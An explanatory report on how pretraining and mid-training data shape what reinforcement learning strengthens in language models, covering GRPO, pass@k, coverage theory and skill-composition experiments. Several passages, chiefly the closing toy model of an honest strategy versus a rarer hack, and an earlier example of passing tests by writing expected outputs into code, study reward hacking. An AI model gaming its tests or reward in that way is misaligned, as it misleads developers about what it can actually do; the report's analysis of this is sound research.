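# How pretraining data shapes what reinforcement learning finds in language models

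## Training stages, sampling and reward

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, it draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model in stages. In the earlier stages, it learns to imitate existing text. In reinforcement learning, usually the final stage, it writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the training program makes the higher-scoring answers more probable.

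This final stage is unusual because the model produces its own training material. Only answers the model writes can be graded, and what it writes depends on the data it was trained on before. Earlier data can therefore indirectly influence reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about how strong this influence is, and they have only begun to use it deliberately.

### From raw text to a starting model

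Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of its Olmo 3 models, so they are a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of about six trillion tokens of crawled text, including a large collection of academic PDFs converted to plain text. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the network's weights so that the true next token gets a higher probability. The resulting base model can continue a forum thread or a Python file convincingly, but it has learned only which text tends to follow which, and it does not reliably behave like an assistant.

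Mid-training keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training (all later training), typically on more specialised data with some general text mixed in. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering. To prepare the model for post-training, the developers also included instructions and "thinking traces" (written-out reasoning that leads up to an answer).

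A more recent recipe from NVIDIA moves much further from web text. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) mid-train on up to 500 billion tokens meant for coding agents, which work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. About 41% of the mix is code changes from GitHub with the surrounding code and discussion, 20% is whole code repositories, and 10% is records of agents at work. Another 20% repeats pretraining data so that the model keeps its general abilities. Pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent records, so without this stage a base model has been trained on hardly any examples of calling a tool, reading an error and recovering.

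The next stage is a cold start, a short round of supervised training on worked solutions. The model still predicts tokens, but each example now pairs a prompt with a response to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes collecting thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style to train the reasoning model R1. So few examples cannot add much knowledge. They mostly change the format and length of the model's answers and whether it reasons aloud. Jason Wei's post *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* gives a practitioner's reason for this stage: imitation gets the model to a nonzero pass rate, after which it does better to learn from its own attempts.

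Developers can skip the cold start. DeepSeek-AI trained a sibling model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, and its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Singhal and colleagues observed in their own training, as others had before them, that very long supervised stages can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. In this report, "starting model" means the model that enters reinforcement learning, whatever stages came before.

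Pretraining uses far more data than the later stages. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in mid-training (including a phase that teaches it to handle long documents) and 45 billion in all of post-training, which is less than 1% of the total. In reinforcement learning, only the prompts and a way of checking answers come from outside, and the model generates the rest of the data.

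### One step of reinforcement learning

An outcome reward scores only the result, giving 1 if the final answer matches the known one or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek-AI used, updates the model by comparing the scores of answers to the same prompt.

The training program has the model answer each prompt several times. Each complete answer is a rollout, and DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 per question. If two of eight rollouts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the group average is 0.25. Subtracting it leaves +0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives advantages of roughly +1.6 and −0.5. The program changes the weights to make the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of the others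 less probable.

Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage. If a correct algebra solution opens with a needless joke, the update makes both the joke and the algebra more likely. Only other rollouts can cancel the effect on the joke, either wrong answers that contain jokes or correct answers that don't.

GRPO also limits each update by penalising drift from a reference copy of the model and capping the ratio between a token's new and old probability. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that under the usual cap of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Rare behaviour therefore becomes more likely only slowly, even when it succeeds. To reduce this effect, *DAPO* raises the upper cap to 28%.

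If all eight answers are wrong, the average reward is 0, every answer's difference from it is 0, and the reward does not change the model. The same happens when all eight are right, because every reward then equals the average of 1. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) gives the probability that all G rollouts in a group score alike as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's probability of solving the problem. For eight rollouts, that is under 1% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.1, and 92% when p is 0.01.

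Empty groups are common. Koyluoglu had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times before any reinforcement learning. On 51.4% of the problems, its answers were all right or all wrong. *DAPO* discards the empty groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Adding this filter to its other changes took a 32-billion-parameter model from 42% to 50% on AIME. Koyluoglu instead predicts which prompts will produce both right and wrong answers, which raised the best gain from training from 4.1 to 5.4 percentage points.

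Neither method works where p is zero, because a problem with no correct rollout provides no successful reasoning to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems for which the model most needs new ways of reasoning. The starting model's coverage, meaning how much probability it assigns to good responses, therefore matters even before the first reward.

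### Measuring what a model can reach

A single accuracy figure hides correct answers that a model gives rarely, so researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.05, pass@1 is 5%, pass@8 is about 34% and pass@64 is about 96%.

Pass@k is most informative across several problems. For example, a test might have one geometry question and one algebra question. Model A gets each right half the time, while model B always solves the geometry question and never the algebra one. Both have an average pass@1 of 50%, but with eight samples A reaches 99.6% and B stays at 50%. A would nearly always have something to learn from reinforcement learning on these two questions, while B never would.

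*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that estimating pass@k by putting a measured success rate p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives figures that are consistently too low. The remedy is to draw more than k answers, count the failures, compute the chance that k answers picked from this pool without replacement would all be failures, and subtract that chance from 1.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning adds anything the base model lacked. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models caught up as k grew. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models, and that training had made those paths more likely to be sampled.

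### Two strengths of the thesis

The claim that earlier data shapes reinforcement learning can mean that the data changes how fast reinforcement learning succeeds (the weak thesis) or that it decides which solution reinforcement learning finds (the strong thesis). The weak thesis can hold without the strong one, since two starting models might reach the same final behaviour, one after a day of training and the other after a month. Under the strong thesis, their final behaviours would have to differ. For example, a coding model can pass a set of tests by solving the problem or by writing the expected outputs into the program. If the tests don't distinguish between the two, both earn the full reward, and whichever the starting model samples more often starts with an advantage.

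There is good evidence that pretraining affects how well reinforcement learning works. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in chess, where they could control everything the model had read. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied GRPO to puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was right. Models that had learned to predict human moves better also scored higher on puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Longer pretraining also made reward rise faster during reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. These comparisons mainly vary how much a model has read, so they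 don't show what a different choice of text would do.

The evidence for the strong thesis is more mixed. One extreme case in its favour is training on random scores, which carry no information about the answers. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tried this with 100 mathematics prompts. A Qwen model that already leaned heavily towards mathematics got better at it, while an Olmo 3 model fell from 86% to about 32% on a test of school arithmetic. Random scores cannot explain why the two models changed in opposite directions, so the most plausible explanation is what each was already likely to write. But nobody would choose such a reward in practice, and an informative one can correct the starting model's leanings.

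Reinforcement learning sometimes corrects the starting model's preferences a lot. In the chess experiments, training on easy puzzles mostly amplified right moves that the starting model already favoured, but training on hard puzzles also made right moves more likely when they had been nearly absent (and strengthened some wrong ones). Clay and colleagues took a single AIME problem that their starting model solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the final answer raised this to 10.2%, while giving partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%, and the model combined steps into solutions unlike the reference derivation. The experiment used only one problem and a hand-built reward, so the evidence is narrow, but it is hard to reconcile with any claim that the starting model determines the outcome regardless of the reward. The strong thesis is most plausible where reward depends only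 on the result and several routes lead to it.

### From exploration to priors

This difficulty, known as the exploration problem, long predates the use of reinforcement learning on language models. An agent that starts by acting at random has to reach a reward by chance before it can learn from one. This is easier in games like Go, where every finished game has a winner, even when both players are weak. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo started by imitating human games, but its successor AlphaZero became stronger through self-play alone.

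A model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^51 attempts. Shen and colleagues therefore take it as settled that a model needs pretraining before reinforcement learning, and ask only how good the pretrained model has to be.

*The Second Half*, a 2025 essay by the researcher Shunyu Yao, divides reinforcement learning into three components: the algorithm, the environment and the priors, meaning what the agent has before it starts. According to Yao, researchers spent decades working on algorithms and started nearly every experiment from scratch. OpenAI then focused on environments, and tried to turn the internet and the computer into games for agents to play. This led to agents that could play the video game Dota and control robotic hands, but not to agents that could use a computer, and skill in one domain did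 not carry over to another. Yao argues that language pretraining was missing, and that researchers should have reversed their priorities, putting priors first, then environments, then algorithms.

Yao also suggests why priors help so much once a model can reason in words. Reasoning adds endless options, which should make learning hopeless, like adding infinitely many empty boxes to a game in which one box holds a million dollars. But a pretrained model has seen similar boxes before, so it does not choose blindly.

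Yao argues from experience and history and reports no experiment. The essay's remark that the algorithm "might be the most trivial part" goes too far, since the *DAPO* team raised the AIME score of the same base model from 30% to 50% largely by changing the algorithm. Yao also uses "priors" to mean language pretraining as a whole, and does not address which documents in pretraining or mid-training produce which behaviour after reinforcement learning.

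### Capabilities and dispositions

Most research so far concerns capabilities, meaning what a model can do given a suitable prompt and enough attempts. Pass@k at a large k measures these fairly well. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, including unscored ones. A model may be able to write a deceptive message but hardly ever write one, so a test of either its capability or its disposition to deceive is a poor guide to the other.

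Before reinforcement learning, researchers have taught models habits such as checking a result or backing out of a dead end. These habits produce more right answers, so an outcome reward can strengthen them. Many other traits need their own reward. For R1, DeepSeek-AI used fixed rules to check reasoning problems, but trained separate models to score helpfulness and safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It used the preference-based scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

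When the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, two rollouts in the same group that reach the same correct answer both score 1 and get the same advantage, even if one admits that a step was a guess and the other hides it. Unless admitting to guesses is correlated with being correct, the reward makes it neither more nor less common, and how often the finished model does it will depend largely on how often the starting model did.

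## How likely a behaviour must be before reward can strengthen it

Reinforcement learning can strengthen any behaviour that the model sometimes produces and the reward function scores highly, with no fixed minimum probability. But the rarer the behaviour, the more rollouts a developer has to run before one succeeds, and some behaviours are so rare that the developer can't afford enough rollouts.

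### The cost of the first success

The chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is pass@8, which depends on the success rate p of each rollout.

| Success rate per rollout | Groups of eight with a success | Average number of groups until the first success | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 125 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 13 | 104 |
| 10% | 57% | 1.8 | 14 |

If a behaviour has a small probability p of appearing in each rollout, the chance that it appears in a group of eight is close to 8p, so a behaviour that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many rollouts to appear. Larger groups hardly change this. *I-SDPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for groups where nothing succeeds, calculates that at p = 0.1 a group of 16 has no successes 18.5% of the time. The figure for a group of eight is 43%, but the larger group needs twice as many rollouts. Rollouts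 are used most efficiently at intermediate success rates. According to *DRIFT* (2026), at least 83.2% of groups contain both right and wrong answers when the success rate is between 20% and 80%.

The first success takes the most rollouts, because each success makes the next one more likely. GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success, giving a lone success in a group of eight an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If, for illustration, every success made the behaviour 20% more likely, getting from 0.1% to just over 10% would take 26 successes and about 6,000 rollouts, more than half of them for the first four successes.

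*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems with no correct rollout during training and found a correlation of −0.86 with the model's performance. Weaker models fail more problems anyway, so the correlation doesn't show how much the lack of correct rollouts harms training.

Some methods get a training signal from these groups. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group average with a fixed reference, giving every right answer +1 and every wrong one −1. Training on an all-wrong group then lowers the probability of those answers, and the paper proves that on average this raises the chance of a success in later groups. But the proof applies only when p, the probability of success, is above zero, and the push towards correct answers shrinks as their probability does, so the method gives almost no help to a behaviour that is nearly absent.

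*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) makes success more likely by giving the model the start of a known solution and letting it write the rest, so the method works only on problems that already have a solution available. On a set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. Providing the start of a solution made a substantial fraction of the unsolved training problems learnable.

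### Coverage and the price of exploration

A cleverer algorithm might search more purposefully and so avoid the price. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove limits on how far this can go. They describe the starting model by its coverage coefficient:

C_cov = the largest value, over all prompts x and responses y, of π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

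Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model answers prompt x with response y, and π\*(y | x) is that probability for the best model training could reach. The best model is the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the best model would write a certain correct proof 90% of the time and the starting model 0.09% of the time. The ratio π\*/π_ref is then 1,000, and the starting model needs about 1,100 attempts on average to write the proof once.

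The theory distinguishes the number of responses an algorithm samples from the number it has graded. Many popular methods, including GRPO, explore passively, meaning that they sample from the current model and learn from whatever responses it produces. Earlier work had shown that one passive method needs, in bad cases, a number of graded responses that grows with the coverage coefficient. Active methods look for informative responses, and the number of grades they need can be independent of coverage, but nobody knows how to run them efficiently.

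Foster and colleagues prove that the sampling requirement remains even then. With rewards scaled to a maximum of 1, any algorithm in their framework that has fewer than an eighth of all possible responses graded must, in the worst case, draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smallest of C_cov, e^(1/(2β)) and e^(β²d/2), where d is the number of features that distinguish responses. Grading an eighth of all possible responses is infeasible for text.

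The proof uses a case with a single good response, unknown to the algorithm, that the starting model almost never gives. The algorithm can keep sampling until the response appears, which takes about C_cov draws, or it can try parameter settings blindly, which takes an amount of work that grows exponentially with d. The quantity e^(1/(2β)) appears because the drift penalty limits how much more probable the best model can make any response.

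The paper also gives an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few grades. It samples many pairs of responses from the starting model but asks for grades only when a pair differs in ways that the graded pairs don't yet cover. The number of responses it must sample still grows with the coverage coefficient. This trade-off works well when people do the grading. When a program checks the answers with almost no compute, most of the compute goes to sampling, and the amount of sampling needed depends on coverage.

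These are worst-case results for a simplified model in which training adjusts only a last layer on top of fixed features. The hard case has just one prompt, so the model can't use other prompts to help it find the hidden response. Real training sets contain easier problems, and what a model learns from them may carry over. The paper also shows that, under an extra assumption about the best model, exploring step by step can reduce the work required, which then depends on the coverage of single steps rather than whole responses. The difference can be large because the probabilities of the steps multiply. For example, a model that gets each of four steps right 10% of the time produces a complete solution once in 10,000 attempts.

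### Why cross-entropy is a poor guide

Since C_cov is a worst-case ratio, one good response that the model never gives makes it infinite, even if the model covers everything else well. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a finer measure, the coverage profile:

Cov_N = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N, when y is drawn from π

In this formula, π̂ is the pretrained model, and π is the distribution it should cover, such as the pretraining data or a model that solves the task. The coverage profile is the share of responses from π that are at least N times less likely under the pretrained model than under π, so a lower value is better. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work.

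Developers usually track pretraining by cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model gives to real text. Apart from a constant that depends only on the text, cross-entropy is the average of log(π/π̂). The coverage profile is instead the share of responses for which π/π̂ exceeds N. A model can have low cross-entropy and still give some responses far less probability than π does.

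Suppose model A makes every good response seven times too rare, and the rest of its answers are junk. Its average log ratio is about 1.9. Model B gives 90% of the good responses slightly more than their proper probability and makes the remaining 10% three million times too rare. Its average is about 1.4, so B has the better cross-entropy. But A can cover all the good responses with a few dozen samples, while B will miss a tenth of them at any practical number of samples. If that tenth contains the behaviour a developer wants to reward, A is the better starting model.

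A model can also have a terrible cross-entropy when the gaps in its coverage are harmless. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that rarely lands heads. If the true rate of heads is 0.1% and the model trains on 500 flips, there is a 61% chance that all of them are tails. The model that best fits the data then gives heads a probability of zero, so its expected cross-entropy is infinite, even though it misses only 0.1% of outcomes.

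Cross-entropy is even less informative for longer responses, because small errors at each token add up. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the error in the average log ratio grew in proportion to the length of the problem, but the coverage profile ended up about the same at every length. Their main theorem explains why. Next-token prediction improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, and the bound on coverage does not depend explicitly on length.

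In the same task, the average log ratio kept improving throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse. The two predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the best cross-entropy could therefore end up with a worse starting point for later training.

The theory requires the data to contain good responses. If only a tenth of the responses in the data are correct, the guarantee becomes ten times weaker, and if none are, there is no guarantee. This supports the view that the choice of text matters as well as its amount. But the proofs are about best-of-N sampling. Chen and colleagues say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are unknown, and experiments on combined skills show why they are hard to determine.

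### Rewarding combinations of known skills

A model may be able to produce each part of a solution without ever producing the whole. If reinforcement learning can combine the parts, earlier training data does not have to contain the finished behaviour. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether it can, using 25 functions that transform a string, for example by removing its vowels or reversing it. They gave the functions meaningless names, such as func_16, so that a model couldn't infer from the name what a function did.

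Training had two stages. First, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answered problems whose prompts included a function's definition. The researchers kept its correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts and trained the model on these prompts and answers, so it had to memorise what each function name meant. It saw only one function at a time in this stage. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, without definitions, and based the reward only on the final string. They then tested it on combinations of functions that they had left out of the second stage.

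Practice on single functions brought the model's accuracy on them to about 90%, but left it below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. Practice on pairs gave 64% on new pairs. It also raised accuracy on chains of three from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to about 15%, though the model had never practised either. Repeatedly training the model to imitate its own correct answers to the same pair problems was less effective, giving only 15% on pairs and at most 2.6% on chains of three.

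Practising on pairs also changed the model's errors. Before, in over half of its answers to three-function problems, the model ignored the combination and worked out just one function. Afterwards it never did this, and most of its mistakes were errors in applying a single function. The improvement also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from about 17% to 35% without any reinforcement learning on Countdown, but only in a model that had already learned the game's basic skills.

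Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning only makes existing reasoning paths more likely. The result does show that a model can learn to solve a combination reliably even when the preceding training stage didn't include it. But the starting model could already solve some pairs given enough attempts. The algorithm also discarded every group in which all 16 rollouts were right or all were wrong, so the model learned only from prompts on which it sometimes succeeded.

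Rewarding skills separately does not seem to be enough to teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to above 69% accuracy, but in almost all cases they still failed at problems that needed two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on separate skills did not reliably produce the combination, although training on combined tasks did improve the separate skills.

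Even rewarding a model for combining skills can fail. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic with eleven numbers whose names had been shuffled, so that it couldn't rely on ordinary mathematics. The model first learned two kinds of problem through supervised training, and was then rewarded for solving chains of three to five problems, where each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning substantially improved performance on these chains if the supervised data had included chains of two, but didn't improve it if the data had included only separate problems.

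Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The most likely explanation is that Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from single problems to chains of at least three. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar gap with chains of four string functions. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. After supervised training on combined examples, accuracy was about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half the token budget.

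### Two operations and three small models

Qu (2026) tested this explanation more directly in *Primitives and Paths* by varying the starting model's training data and measuring how often the model succeeded before any reward. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 72914 becomes 29147. G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 72914 becomes 02914. Each problem asks for two to four operations, including both F and G, and the model is rewarded only if every intermediate string is right.

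Qu used supervised training to make different versions of three small models: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Some versions learned only F, while others learned F and G separately without seeing them mixed. Qu then gave copies of each version 100 or 300 examples of mixed problems. All versions went through the same 150 updates of GRPO, three times each. The table shows how often a single attempt solved a new problem before and after reinforcement learning.

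| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 100 mixed examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

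The models that had learned F and G separately performed each almost perfectly on its own, but none solved any of the 150 test problems, even with 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning did not help the two Qwen models, but it raised Gemma's score to 48%.

Qu looked through Gemma's training logs and found the probable reason. Before reinforcement learning, the model had solved six of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six exactly once, its success rate was about 0.005% across all 128,000 attempts but about 1.6% on those six prompts, high enough for 12% of groups of eight attempts to contain a success. The explanation came after the result and is based on one model, but it fits the arithmetic well.

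With 100 mixed examples, both Qwen models that knew the two operations began to succeed about 5% of the time, and reinforcement learning then worked. Besides making existing solutions more reliable, it let this version of Qwen2.5 apply what it learned from success on a few problems to others. The model could solve 7% of the test problems within 64 attempts before reinforcement learning and 32% afterwards.

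The same 100 examples had no effect on models that knew only F. With 300 examples, these models began to succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts, which was enough for reinforcement learning to raise their success rate to between 17% and 40%. They still could not perform G on its own, because they had learned it only as part of longer solutions. So a model doesn't need to master each part separately, although knowing the parts seems to make combined examples more effective.

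Qu uses two measurements to describe a starting model: how often it produces complete solutions within an affordable number of samples, and how reliably it carries out the weakest of the required steps on its own. Together they define three regimes:

- **Amplification:** the model performs the steps reliably and already produces complete solutions, so reinforcement learning makes them more frequent.
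- **Composition-limited:** the model performs the steps reliably but rarely or never combines them. Reward can help if some successes are within reach. Otherwise the model needs combined examples, easier problems or rewards for intermediate steps.
- **Acquisition-limited:** the model lacks at least one step and rarely produces a complete solution. More supervised training or mid-training has to supply what is missing.

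The boundaries depend on how many rollouts a developer can run, and Qu offers no principled way to set them. The experiment also doesn't establish that the second measurement predicts anything the first doesn't. A test can easily misclassify a model. On the 150 test problems, Gemma looked exactly like the two models that went on to gain nothing.

### What "discover" can mean

Yuan and colleagues began with a large pretrained model, which may have already learned how to combine functions from code in its training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. The language's rules replace a short string of letters with a single letter, or the reverse. The pretraining data contained only single steps, one after another. They then used reinforcement learning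 to train the model to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. Many of the strings were too long to reduce in single steps within that limit.

In the two hardest test sets, the starting model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model would rewrite "bae" directly as "a". The reward didn't depend on whether each rewrite was valid, yet the model mostly learned valid ones, because the invalid ones appeared more often in failed attempts.

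The researchers then replicated the main result with Qwen3-4B on a task of simplifying logical circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved circuits that were too long to simplify one step at a time, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 27 of 40 in the easiest group of these circuits within 16 attempts, and 4 of 40 in the hardest. It also correctly used one kind of shortcut that it had never seen and that no training problem had required.

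Reinforcement learning can produce solutions that would never turn up in any practical number of samples from the starting model. In the artificial language, though, the training problems included many that the starting model could already solve, and none as hard as the two hardest test sets. Rewards on the easier problems strengthened the first shortcuts, which then helped the model solve harder problems. This is how it got past the barrier in Foster and colleagues' proof, which considers a single prompt with no easier problem to learn from.

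"Discover" can therefore mean two things. A model may already produce a complete solution occasionally, and reward makes that solution common. Or it may practically never produce the solution, but build it from parts it has by first learning to solve easier problems that already earn some reward. None of these experiments shows a model discovering a behaviour when neither that behaviour nor any simpler version of it had ever earned a reward.

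Earlier data affects both kinds of discovery. Qu's mixed examples supplied complete solutions. Abdulsalam and colleagues changed only how the parts of solutions were arranged in the pretraining data. In one version, steps that shorten a string often followed one another. In another, these steps were about equally common overall but more scattered, and the model produced far fewer valid shortcuts after the same reinforcement learning. The difference therefore came from the pretraining data, as the strong thesis predicts.

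## Which of several rewarded behaviours comes to dominate

A starting model often has more than one way to earn reward. It might solve a word problem in prose or by writing a short program, or pass a coding test by writing correct code or by cheating. Reinforcement learning tends to make one rewarded behaviour far more common than the alternatives. A simple mathematical model explains much of how this happens and why the starting probabilities matter, but experiments with language models only partly agree with it.

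### Probability times advantage

Treat each way of answering a prompt as one behaviour. The model gives behaviour i a score z_i, known as a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

Raising one logit makes its behaviour more likely and every other behaviour less likely. If behaviour i earns an average reward of r_i, the average over everything the model does is

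r̄ = p_1 r_1 + p_2 r_2 + … + p_n r_n

Policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes GRPO, change each logit in proportion to its effect on r̄. A small increase in z_i raises p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers each other probability p_j at the rate p_i p_j. The effect on r̄ is therefore

p_i(1 − p_i) r_i − p_i × (the sum of p_j r_j over all other behaviours j)

The terms that contain two probabilities add up to p_i r̄, which leaves p_i(r_i − r̄).

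The difference r_i − r̄ is the advantage of behaviour i, the same comparison GRPO makes by subtracting the group average. So each behaviour's logit grows in proportion to its probability times its advantage. The probability matters because a model learns only from the rollouts it produces. If two behaviours have the same advantage but one is ten times as common, the more common one's logit grows ten times as fast.

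### When two behaviours earn the same reward

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 10% of the time and by method B 5% of the time, and fails the other 85%. Either method earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.15 and both methods have an advantage of 0.85. A's logit grows at a rate of 0.085 and B's at 0.0425, so A becomes more common relative to B, which widens the difference between their growth rates. If we run the equations forward until the model succeeds 90% of the time, A accounts for 79% of answers and B for 11%, making A about seven times as common as B, up from twice as common at the start.

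Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that this holds in general. They describe a model as a mixture of fixed behaviours with weights w_i, which are the softmax of adjustable logits, and let gradient ascent change the logits continuously. Their Proposition 2.1 applies whenever the behaviours do not all earn the same reward, and it has two parts:

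- **Concentration:** the weight of every behaviour that earns less than the highest reward tends to zero.
- **Amplification:** if behaviours i and j both earn the highest reward and i starts with more weight, the ratio w_i/w_j is strictly increasing.

The proof of amplification uses the quantity v_i = e^(−z_i), which shrinks as a behaviour's logit grows. For two behaviours with the same reward, v changes at the same rate, so the difference between their v values stays constant. The starting values in the example can be scaled to 1 divided by each behaviour's probability, which makes v_A 10 and v_B 20, so v_B stays 10 above v_A. The ratio of A's probability to B's is v_B/v_A, or 1 + 10/v_A, which rises because v_A keeps shrinking as long as the model sometimes fails.

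Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how far this goes. In the simple model, one behaviour's share approaches 100%, and it is the one of the best behaviours that started out most likely. The growth rates of all the logits add up to zero, so the sum of the logits never changes. As the logits of the failing behaviours fall without limit, the logit of at least one of the best behaviours must rise without limit. Because the differences in v are constant, only the one that started out most likely can do this.

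The reward itself doesn't require this concentration. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that a model which always gives the same correct answer and a model which spreads its probability evenly over all correct answers both earn the maximum reward. The concentration comes from how training changes the logits. Barzdukas and colleagues show that it disappears under natural gradient ascent, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the logits. The ratio of A to B would then stay at two to one. A real network has no separate logit for each behaviour, and one update changes many behaviours at once, so neither version describes it exactly.

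### An honest strategy and a rarer hack

Reward and starting probability can also favour different behaviours. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, illustrates this with a toy model in which an AI can either solve each problem honestly or use a hack. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0. The AI can solve 80% of the problems honestly, so honest work earns 0.8 on average. The hack always works, so it earns 1.

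Suppose the starting model works honestly 10% of the time, hacks 1% of the time and fails otherwise. Its average reward is 0.09.

| Behaviour | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Growth of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.071 |
| Hacking | 0.01 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.0091 |
| Failure | 0.89 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.0801 |

Hacking has the larger advantage, but honest work is ten times as common, so its logit grows almost eight times as fast. At this stage nearly any success earns far more than the average reward, so the difference between 0.8 and 1 hardly matters.

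The difference starts to matter once failures are rare. If the model works honestly 98% of the time, hacks 2% of the time and never fails, its average reward is 0.804. Honest work earns slightly less than this average, so its logit falls at a rate of 0.0039, and the logit for hacking rises at the same rate. Hacking then spreads, slowly at first because it is rare.

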